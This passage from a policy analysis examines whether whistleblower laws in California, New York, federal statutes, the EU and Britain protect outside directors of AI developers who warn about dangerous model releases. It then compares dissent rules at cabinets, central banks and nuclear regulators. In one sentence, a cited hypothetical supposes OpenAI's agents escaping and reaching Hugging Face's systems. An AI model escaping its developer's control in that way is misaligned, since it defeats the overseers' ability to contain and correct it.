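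That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared involved no lawbreaking. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over safety criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

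The letter's signatories saw the board as a place to send warnings, but they did not expect much of it. A California State Assembly committee quoted their view of unusual governance arrangements like OpenAI's: "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this." They asked for nothing for directors who might need to give a warning themselves, and neither California's 2025 law nor the main bill in Congress mentions such directors.

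### Dangers that break no law

California's SB 53 does not forbid risky releases. The company whose board voted 4–3 to release a model that could help someone make a virus may therefore have complied with it fully, if the company was honest about its tests and followed its own safety framework. A director who thinks the model could kill thousands of people would then have no violation to report, so a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not protect her if she reported the danger.

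Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of danger or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal. SB 53 does some of both. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths would not qualify. It also notes that a cyberattack ordered by a human would not count, however large. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a danger to even one person.

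SB 53 also made it illegal for a large developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or ignore its own safety framework, and California already protected employees who report violations of the law. Securities law can likewise turn a safety failure at a listed company into a violation. If management tells investors that a model passed a test it had failed, that may be fraud. These laws don't help someone who reports a risk that the company is open about and takes anyway.

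### California's "covered employee"

As passed by the California Legislature, SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An outside director on a safety committee does similar work but is not an employee. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that neither SB 53 nor the rest of California's labor code protects board members. An executive who is also a director, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, has a better claim to protection because he has a job at the company.

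Legislators deliberately narrowed the category. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the bill's late amendments. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the bill's sponsor later could not recall key details of those amendments.

People in the category get fairly strong protection. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over them. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can issue an order protecting her while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. The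 state penalty for retaliation is $10,000, far below the maximum for other breaches of SB 53.

This shift in the burden of proof matters because companies usually have another explanation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. A director whose colleagues drop her from a safety committee would face the same problem, and SB 53 would not shift the burden of proof in her favor.

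The list of permitted recipients creates a risk for employees who confide in a director. The board as a whole has authority over everyone at the company, but an outside director acting alone normally has none, so an employee who tells only that director about a catastrophic risk might not be protected by the law. The director should refer the employee to the attorney general or to the company's anonymous internal channel.

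New York's law covers individual contractors as well as employees, so a paid outside director could argue that she is a contractor. The question is unsettled, but the argument is weak because directors supervise a company's management instead of working under it. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has separately invited workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* described. A director could presumably use the portal too, but it would not protect her from her board.

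### Retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which added section 1514A to the federal criminal code. The section bars a listed company from retaliating against "an employee" who reports fraud or a breach of SEC rules. It therefore covers Anthropic's staff but generally not OpenAI's, because OpenAI is private.

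Robert Moody Jr. tested whether the section also covers advisory board members. He was an independent insurance agent who sold policies for American National Insurance and was an unelected advisory member of its board. He complained to the directors and officers about alleged securities violations, then sued on the company's behalf. By his account, the company removed him from the advisory board, canceled its contracts with his firm and announced that it would end the firm's office lease.

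In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020), Judge Jeffrey Brown of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that only an employee can sue, and only against his own employer. Moody had relied on a federal regulation that defines an employee broadly enough to include anyone "presently or formerly working for" the company, but Brown rejected the argument. He expressly declined to extend the section to board members, "whether elected or advisory", who are not otherwise employees. Sitting on a board does not make a director an employee, though a separate job at the company can.

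A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but Brown followed settled principles, and an earlier North Carolina case made the same distinction between directors who also work for the company and those who don't. An outside director at Anthropic would probably lose on this point.

An outside director can qualify as a whistleblower under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but she probably has no claim if the company retaliates by removing her from the board. The Act defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information about a securities violation. She must report to the SEC, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that a person who complains only inside the company does not qualify. However, the ban on retaliation applies to an "employer" that punishes a whistleblower in the "terms and conditions of employment", and losing a board seat probably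 isn't a change in those terms.

One part of Sarbanes-Oxley does protect directors. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* notes that the act created a criminal penalty for retaliating against informants. That provision protects "any person" who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense, and it carries up to ten years in prison. But only federal prosecutors can enforce it, and they would have to prove that whoever harmed the director meant to retaliate. It does not apply to a report made only to a state attorney general.

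Directors are more exposed to these laws as defendants in retaliation claims. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2015), a federal court in California let the company's former chief lawyer pursue such claims against individual directors. An outside director who votes to dismiss a safety researcher for going to the SEC might therefore be sued under laws that would not protect her if she had made the report herself.

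### When a company may not silence or sue her

A director without a salary may worry more about being sued than about retaliation. Some federal rules protect a report regardless of who makes it.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any person to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The word "individual" includes directors, and once a director has contacted the SEC, its staff can talk directly to the director without asking the company's lawyers. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements on similar grounds. OpenAI replied that its policy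 protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so a director cannot sue under it herself. The rule has an exception for agreements about what lawyers learn while representing a client, so handing over the board's legal advice would be much riskier than handing over test results. It is unclear whether a company could sue her for breach of the duty of loyalty. The rule bans "any action" to impede a report, which is broad enough to include such a suit, but it specifically names only confidentiality agreements.

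Trade secret law offers protection that does not depend on the SEC. A model's design and its unpublished test results may be trade secrets, and a company can normally sue anyone who discloses them. Under section 1833(b) of the same federal code, an "individual" is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law
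- or in a court filing made under seal.

A director can use this protection before deciding whether to report, since it lets her show the documents to her own lawyer, who can tell her whether the company may have broken the law. She should be able to prove that she shared them only to get that advice. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a court in Massachusetts declined at the outset to dismiss a company's suit against an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because he had not yet shown what he meant to do with them.

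The immunity applies only to reports of suspected violations of law, so it does not protect a director who discloses a legal but dangerous release. It also does not mention contracts or fiduciary duties, so the company could still sue her for breaching those. Courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reported wrongdoing to the government. It is unsettled how far they would do the same for a director, who owes the company a duty of loyalty.

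The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million, but it restricts awards to directors. A director generally can't claim one if somebody else told her about the misconduct or if she learned of it through the company's procedures for handling violations. That describes most of what reaches a board. The restriction falls away if:

- she reasonably believes that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors
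- she reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation
- or 120 days have passed since she told the audit committee, the chief lawyer or the compliance chief, or since she learned of the problem in circumstances suggesting that they already knew.

In 2015 the SEC paid about half a million dollars to a former company officer who had waited out the 120 days. The restriction affects only the award, so a director who reports a fraud on the first day gives up a possible payment but keeps whatever protection the other rules give her. She should not wait four months for the money if people are in danger.

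### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. It would protect a "covered individual" who reports a violation of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. The individual could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a suitable person inside the company.

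Sayidali and colleagues consider an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's agents would escape and reach Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected him if he had warned the government. Under the bill, he would have needed only a reasonable belief that OpenAI was failing to deal with the danger. Federal law has used a similar test for government employees for decades, they write, and courts have not required those employees to wait for a catastrophe.

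The bill would probably not protect an outside director. Its definition of a covered individual "includes" current and former employees and independent contractors. A director could argue that "includes", unlike "means", leaves the list open. The bill's loose definition of an employer, as anyone who pays a covered individual for work, might also help her. But the ban on retaliation again concerns the terms of employment or of a contractor's work. The remedies also suit a director poorly. Twice her lost pay would be a small sum for many directors, and a court would hesitate to reinstate someone to a seat that stockholders are entitled to fill. A ban on suing people over protected reports would help her more. The bill does not expressly include one, though it does bar contracts that waive the rights it creates.

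The U.S. Senate referred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to its health, education, labor and pensions committee in May 2025. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

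In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House approved its version of the bill in July by 219 to 206, while the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

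Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could take protection away. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of one of its sponsors expects the Act to replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. If the Act also replaced SB 53's protections for employees, they would be worse off unless Congress passed equivalent protections.

### The European Union names directors

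Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, covers people who learn of a breach through their work. Article 4 includes members of the "administrative, management or supervisory body of an undertaking, including non-executive members", as well as shareholders and volunteers, and its list is only a minimum. A board observer such as Paul Christiano or one of Anthropic's trustees would therefore have a reasonable argument for protection in principle.

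The directive protects against lawsuits as well as retaliation. A director is not liable for breaking a confidentiality rule if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. No contract can waive this protection. It also covers claims over trade secrets, but the directive leaves lawyers' professional privilege intact. If she suffers harm after reporting, whoever caused it has to prove that they had a different reason.

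Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of the act. The directive, too, protects reports of breaches, not of dangers as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing the virus model without adequate safeguards might be a breach. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, which would let her report before the release. A dangerous release is therefore much more likely to be illegal in the EU than in the United States.

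She may go straight to an authority without telling the company first. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Going public is harder. The directive protects public disclosure only if:

- she has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally three months and sometimes six
- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, for example because it could cause irreversible harm
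- or she reasonably believes that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would expose her to retaliation.

The directors of Mistral, a French developer, have the clearest claim to this protection. How much it would help a director of Anthropic or OpenAI is unsettled. She could report a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, but each member state's courts apply the directive through national law. If the company removed her in the United States and sued her in Delaware, the court there might well not apply European law.

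### Britain's test for a "worker"

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects reports that somebody's health or safety is at risk, even if the danger breaks no law, as well as reports of lawbreaking. But the Act protects only "workers", meaning employees and people with a contract to do work personally for another party that is not their client or customer.

Nigel MacLennan was an unpaid trustee and president-elect of the British Psychological Society, a charity. According to Civil Society's *Tribunal raises question of whether trustees should be protected as whistleblowers* (2024), he reported governance failings to the charity regulator, and the society expelled him in May 2021 over allegations of "persistent bullying", which he denied. He claimed to have made 13 protected disclosures, four of them before he took office.

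The British Psychological Society elected Nigel MacLennan instead of hiring him, did not dictate his duties and did not pay him. An employment tribunal rejected his claim because he had no contract. In *Dr Nigel MacLennan v The British Psychological Society* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal judge agreed that he had no contract.

MacLennan also relied on human rights law. In an earlier case, a district judge without a contract had won whistleblower protection because denying it would have discriminated against her in her right to freedom of expression. The tribunal distinguished MacLennan's case mainly because he was unpaid. The appeal judge thought this reasoning was too narrow. As BCLP's *Can only workers be whistleblowers?* (2026) explains, the tribunal should also have considered how much responsibility his role carried and how likely he was to come across wrongdoing. The judge sent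 that part of the claim back for reconsideration without deciding whether charity trustees count as workers.

These factors favor company directors, who have considerable responsibility and are well placed to discover wrongdoing. A paid outside director with a letter of appointment would also find it easier than MacLennan to show that she has a contract, so she might qualify as a worker without the human rights argument. But *MacLennan* does not settle that, because it concerned an unpaid charity volunteer.

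### Whether protecting directors would invite leaks

The objection to protecting directors, as the EU does, is that they know too much and already have other remedies. A researcher may know about one bad test, while a director also knows the company's finances, its legal advice and what each colleague argued. If directors who lost a close vote could always take the dispute to a regulator, management would tell the board less and directors would speak less freely. A director might also threaten to report in order to win a vote. Employees need protection because they have little power and may lose their livelihoods, whereas directors can demand documents, record their dissent and appeal to whoever elected them.

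Much of this is a good argument against letting directors publish secrets, but a confidential report to an authority is different. An attorney general does not compete or negotiate with the company, unlike the investor whom Simon Michael briefed about Shocking Technologies' weak bargaining position. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and legislators could easily write a similar exemption for directors. A law can also require a reasonable belief in a serious danger, which would exclude most boardroom disputes. A director's other remedies all depend on her colleagues or on whoever appoints the board, so they fail when those people have already accepted the risk.

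A report may not stay confidential, because an authority that takes it seriously may sue, as California did over OpenAI's testing failures. A lawsuit would harm the company, but officials would examine the evidence first, and they are much less likely to sue over a trivial complaint.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should go further and protect a warning whatever channel it takes, because American law punishes workers who choose the wrong audience. The best support for this view is that the officials the law approves may be unable to help. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A director who reported the virus model to the attorney general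 or a federal agency might get a sympathetic hearing but no action.

The EU's staged approach seems better for directors. It protects a confidential report immediately, but protects public disclosure only in an emergency or when the authorities have failed to act or are unlikely to. To copy it, American legislators would have to extend protection to directors and bar companies from suing them over protected reports. They would also have to give some authority the power to act on a danger that is still legal.

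### How the laws compare

An outside director here is one with no other job at the company.

| Law | Does it cover an outside director? | Who can receive the report | What the report can be about | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | No | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Catastrophic danger, breaches of SB 53 | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
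| California, general labor code | No | Government agencies, certain people inside the company | Violations of law | Lawsuit, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, general whistleblower law | Unsettled, probably not | Public bodies, supervisors | Violations of law, substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1514A | No | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Fraud, breaches of SEC rules | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages |
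| Sarbanes-Oxley, criminal provision | Yes, as "any person" | Federal law enforcement officers | Possible federal offenses | Prosecution of whoever retaliates |
| Dodd-Frank, ban on retaliation | Unsettled, probably not | SEC | Securities violations | Reinstatement, double lost pay |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, as an "individual" | SEC | Possible securities violations | SEC action against whoever impedes the report |
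| SEC award rules | Only in limited cases | SEC | Securities violations | 10–30% of the money collected |
| Trade secret immunity, section 1833(b) | Yes, as an "individual" | Officials or an attorney, in confidence; a court, under seal | Suspected violations of law (sealed filings have no such limit) | Immunity from trade secret claims |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably not | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people inside the company | Violations of federal law, substantial and specific danger, security lapses | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages |
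| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Yes, by name | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Remedies for retaliation, immunity for necessary disclosures |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Unsettled | The employer or a regulator; others in limited cases | Violations of law, danger to health or safety | Compensation |

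## Dissent rules on the boards of public bodies

Corporate law does not settle whether an outvoted director must defend the board's decision in public. Many public bodies have written rules on this, but the rules differ. British ministers have to support policies they argued against. The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve publish how each member of their rate-setting committees voted and let the minority explain why. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes dissenting opinions with its decisions.

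### The British Cabinet's united front

Collective responsibility began as a convention of the British Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that runs the government. No statute regulates it (House of Commons Library, 2004). It is meant to let the government present a united position to Parliament and the public.

Under the UK Government's *Ministerial Code* (2025), ministers can "argue freely in private" but must keep a united front once they have reached a decision. They may not reveal what a colleague argued or which committee made the decision. The decision also binds junior ministers who had no part in it. The prime minister judges breaches and can demand an apology from a minister, stop their salary for a period or dismiss them.

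A minister who cannot defend a government policy is expected to resign. In March 2003 Robin Cook left the Cabinet over the coming invasion of Iraq and gave his reasons in the House of Commons that evening. Nobody could sue him for what he said there, because the law protects speech in Parliament. A director who resigns from an AI developer's board over a dangerous model has no comparable place to explain her reasons with that protection.

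British prime ministers have sometimes suspended collective responsibility for a single issue. The 2010–15 coalition government, for example, set it aside for the 2011 referendum on electoral reform, according to the Institute for Government. A company's board could similarly let its directors disagree publicly about AI regulation but not about the company's own releases.

### Codes for the boards of public bodies

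A version of the Cabinet's rule applies to the outside members of UK public boards. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) requires them to support a decision once the board has made it. A member who breaches the code also breaches their terms of appointment, so enforcement is mainly up to the ministers responsible for the body. Members who suspect wrongdoing must report it to the chair or to the senior civil servant in the department that sponsors the body. The code has no procedure for a member who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous.

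Outside members of government departments' own boards are exempt from the duty to support board decisions, because their role is to advise and challenge. The same reasoning might apply to a director whom an AI developer appointed for her independence on safety. The comparison is imperfect because departmental boards mostly advise, while a company's directors make decisions.

Scotland's rules are more detailed. Under the model code in the Scottish Government's *Members of devolved public bodies* (2021), a member promises to support a decision "even if I did not agree with it or vote for it". The Standards Commission for Scotland's *Collective Responsibility* (2025) explains what a member who fundamentally disagrees can do:

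1. She can have her concerns recorded in the minutes.
2. If she is still unhappy, she can ask the chair for a meeting.
3. If she still cannot accept and support the decision, she has to consider resigning.

In the meantime she may not publicly criticize the decision or otherwise undermine it. The rule applies whenever she is acting as a board member, identifies herself as one or could reasonably be taken to be acting as one, including on social media. In Scotland, Paul Christiano's disclaimer that he was speaking as an individual might not have exempted him from this rule. He would probably have complied with it anyway, because his warnings did not attack a decision of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

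Scotland also leaves enforcement to bodies outside the board. An Ethical Standards Commissioner can investigate complaints about a board member, as Wired-Gov's *Ethical standards in public life* explains, and the separate Standards Commission can censure, suspend or disqualify a member who broke the code. The directors of the two AI developers face nothing like this. The Standards Commission cannot act against people who only advise a board or attend its meetings, according to a draft of its *Model Code of Conduct Guidance* (2021), so a board observer would be exempt.

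The Standards Commission's best argument for the rule is that staff can carry out a decision without worrying that a divided board will reverse it. That makes the rule reasonable for a college or a national park, but much less so when the board has approved something that could kill people, because a member who wants to warn them must first resign, losing her vote and her access to information. Even then, her duty of confidentiality may keep her from saying much.

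### Overruled officials who must tell the auditor

British government also has a procedure that lets an official obey a decision without keeping her objection private. The head of each department is its accounting officer, who is personally responsible for how it spends public money. The *Ministerial Code* describes what happens when a minister wants to spend money in a way that the officer thinks would be improper:

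1. The officer sets out the objection in writing.
2. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the officer asks for a written instruction.
3. The officer must obey the instruction, but also sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government on Parliament's behalf.
4. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can then see that the officer was not responsible.

A similar procedure applies when the officer thinks that a plan is poor value for money.

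An AI developer could adapt this fairly easily. If the board approved a release over a director's written safety objection, the company would have to send the objection to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general. The director would not have to decide whether to leak anything, and the company could not plausibly accuse her of disloyalty for following its own procedure. The notice would have to arrive before the release. Auditors can examine wasteful spending afterwards, but an attorney general who learned of a dangerous model a month after its release might be unable to prevent much of the harm. Colleagues might also press a director not to put her objection in writing.

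### Named votes at two central banks

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, who set interest rates by majority vote. By law, its minutes must record how each member voted. An outside member recalled in the Bank's *Independence and responsibility* that when the committee was new, some journalists worried that a split vote would look like a failure. The first split did no harm, and there was no disaster when the committee later outvoted the governor, Mervyn King.

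Since November 2025 the minutes have also included a paragraph on each member's views, a change Bailey (2025) announced in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*. According to Reuters, the first set recorded a 5–4 vote to keep rates at 4%. Two of the four dissenters were deputy governors, who publicly voted against the governor, Andrew Bailey.

The Bank of England's *MPC external communications code* regulates what members may say and when:

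- **Before the decision is published:** Members may not discuss monetary policy publicly during a quiet period that usually begins eight or nine days earlier.
- **Afterwards:** They can explain their own votes, provided they respect the committee's collective statements. They may not reveal more of the discussion than the published record does.
- **Before a speech on policy:** They must give colleagues at least two working days to comment on the text. The code does not give colleagues a veto.

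The US Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 12 voting seats, held by the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks. Under the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2026), these members may explain their own views but must not describe what anyone else argued. They should also avoid revealing anything about their policy views to people who could profit from it, unless they have already said it in public. The committee enforces these rules itself.

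At a meeting that ended on Wednesday, October 28, 2026, the FOMC voted 10–2 to hold rates. It immediately named the two dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, who wanted an increase (Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*). The FOMC's rules barred members from discussing policy publicly from Saturday, October 17, to the end of Thursday, October 29, so Cook and Hammack could not publicly explain their votes until Friday. Dissenters often do this in writing. In *Dissent Statement by Jeff Schmid*, for example, the president of the Kansas City Fed wrote that inflation remained too high and the economy still had momentum.

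Open disagreement has been common at the Fed in 2026. In April, four members dissented, the most since October 1992, according to Business Report's *Fed holds steady on interest rates but cracks are showing*. After three dissents in July, the new chair, Kevin Warsh, said he welcomed a "good family fight" (Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents*).

Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, complained in 2026 that the Bank now emphasizes individual members of its Monetary Policy Committee "at the expense of the collective" (Central Banking's *BoE's MPC statements not sufficiently 'collective', says Bean*). Borrowers need to know what the committee is likely to do next, and nine separate explanations can make that harder to work out.

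The Bank of England uses a different rule for its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. Under the *FPC external communications code*, the committee decides by consensus where it can and votes only if it can't. Its public record must still set out the arguments the members considered, so outsiders can learn that the committee had doubts without learning who had them. This might be a useful compromise for a board whose members fear losing their seats.

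### Why the European Central Bank hides its votes

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its Governing Council includes the heads of those countries' central banks, and it does not publish how they voted. Four weeks after a meeting, it releases an account of the discussion that does not name the speakers. Central Banking reported this arrangement in *ECB to publish unattributed 'accounts' of policy discussions*.

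Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, argued that secrecy lets members support a decision even if they would have preferred another (Central Banking's *Draghi defends ECB's voting opacity*). In the euro area, public votes would also let each government check whether its own central banker had voted for the national interest, when the job is to serve the whole area. VoxEU's *Should ECB minutes be published* concluded that a monetary union of independent states should not publish votes by name.

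A similar problem could arise at Anthropic if votes on releases were public. The founders could check how the three directors they effectively elect had voted, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could check the directors it elects. Monitoring by the Trust may be less of a drawback than monitoring by governments would be at the ECB, because the Trust's job is to hold the board to the company's mission.

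Members of the ECB disagree in public despite its secrecy. Eichengreen, in *ECB should vote in favour of transparency to improve trust*, describes the president presenting a decision as a consensus, after which one or more members issue dissenting statements. He writes that this "makes everyone look silly". The Frankfurt research institute SAFE blamed this on the lack of a formal procedure for making disagreement public. The ECB's statute makes its meetings confidential but, as SAFE points out, neither requires nor forbids publishing individual positions. A member of the MPC, by contrast, can point to her paragraph in the minutes. The ECB's experience suggests that a one-voice policy works badly when members feel strongly and have no approved way to say so.

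### Printed dissents at safety agencies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a closer comparison to an AI developer's board than a committee that sets interest rates, because it decides whether a dangerous technology is safe enough to use. Its commissioners, five when every seat is full, vote by name, and a commissioner who disagrees with a formal decision can publish an opinion with it.

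In February 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with its chair, Gregory Jaczko, dissenting. Eleven months earlier, a tsunami had caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and Jaczko wanted the license to require the resulting safety improvements before the reactors could start up. "I cannot support issuing this license as if Fukushima had never happened," he said. The majority replied that the NRC could impose new requirements later through its normal procedures. The NRC ordered a first set of changes at American plants the following month.

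Jaczko's dissent did not delay the license, but it let readers compare his argument with the majority's answer and then watch whether the NRC kept its word. He accepted the majority's authority, and the public learned without a leak that the head of the agency thought the license was too weak. The dissent is poor evidence of how published opinions affect relations on a board, because Jaczko's four colleagues had already complained to the White House about how he ran the agency.

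Members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, can also add statements to its reports. In 2010 the NTSB blamed the captain's reaction to a stall warning for the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York, which killed 50 people. Its chair, Deborah Hersman, agreed but wanted to list pilot fatigue as a contributing factor. Her colleagues thought the evidence was too weak. The report includes her statement, so airlines and regulators could see that the board disagreed only about fatigue. A director who accepted most of a model's safety evaluation but doubted one test could write a similarly narrow statement.

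| Body | Does the public learn how each member voted? | What can an outvoted member say publicly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Cabinet | No | Nothing against the decision without resigning |
| UK and Scottish public boards | Not normally | Nothing against the decision without resigning |
| Bank of England's MPC | Yes, with the decision | Her own reasons, once the votes are out |
| FOMC | Yes, with the decision | Her own reasons, from the second day after the meeting |
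| ECB's Governing Council | No | There is no formal procedure, though some members speak out |
| NRC | Yes | Her full reasons, printed with the decision |

### What happened when the FOMC learned of its transcripts

Publishing a board's votes is less intrusive than publishing its full discussions. In 1993, under questioning from the chairman of a congressional committee, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan acknowledged that transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings existed. Most members had assumed that staff erased the recordings after using them to write the minutes. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts, including those of past meetings, after a five-year delay.

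Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected to be read. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage did this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using the transcripts to code whether each member spoke against the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with him after 1993.

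Meade had earlier found that members disagreed with Greenspan about 30% of the time in discussion but cast dissenting votes only about 7.5% of the time. The decline was in spoken disagreement, the more sensitive of the two measures. But comparing the years before and after 1993 cannot fully separate the effect of publicity from that of other changes, such as Greenspan's growing reputation.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with part of this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that sorts speech by topic to analyze the transcripts from Greenspan's time as chair, then compared new members with experienced ones. Publicity should affect new members more because they still have a reputation to build. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the economy, would not change the difference between them.

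Publicity changed the newcomers' behavior in two ways:

- **More preparation.** When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures.
- **More conformity.** When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan.

Hansen and his coauthors also measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the extra preparation outweighed the conformity. That is encouraging, but greater influence does not show that the FOMC set better rates. The two studies are consistent, since members can arrive better informed and still be less willing to contradict the chair.

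The FOMC was already publishing its votes before 1993, so the findings are about the effects of making debate public. A company that published only its directors' votes and short reasons might avoid much of the conformity, but it might also get less of the extra preparation.

The Bank of England tried to get the benefits of publicity without encouraging conformity. A review it commissioned from Kevin Warsh, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014), found that the committee spent the first day of its meetings testing ideas and the second explaining and casting votes. Warsh recommended publishing transcripts of the second day after five to ten years and leaving the first day unrecorded, because publicity could have a "chilling effect" on that day's discussion. The Bank now releases transcripts of its decision meetings after eight years.

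How long the FOMC should wait before publishing its transcripts is still in dispute. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants them published sooner to make members more accountable (Koroes 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). Warsh has moved away from openness on guidance about future rates (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). He has also asked a group of outside experts to examine how the Fed communicates (Hindustan Times, *Kevin Warsh Wanted a 'Good Family Fight' at the Fed*).

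### What a company could copy

Warsh's separation of testing ideas from voting would work well for an AI developer's board. Directors could discuss a model freely one day, with only brief minutes, then vote on its release the next day and each give a short written reason. This would let directors raise half-formed doubts safely while leaving a clear record of who opposed the release and why.

Publishing that record would be riskier for a company than for a central bank. An MPC member can explain her vote using public inflation figures, but a director's reason for opposing a release may be a confidential test result that would help a competitor or someone trying to make a weapon. The NRC faces a similar problem and keeps security-sensitive and proprietary details out of its public documents. A director could likewise write that a model failed a biological weapons test without explaining how,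 though even that might tell people which model to try to misuse.

Published dissents can also alarm investors. Share prices have tended to rise after unanimous FOMC votes and fall after dissents, and Chinese companies' shares fell when independent directors publicly dissented. Unlike Anthropic, the Fed does not have to raise money from investors. Dissent at the Fed is also frequent enough for investors to put a single vote in perspective, whereas they would probably take the first published dissent at Anthropic as a sign of crisis. If Anthropic published every vote on a major release, including the unanimous ones, investors could compare a dissent with the company's other votes.

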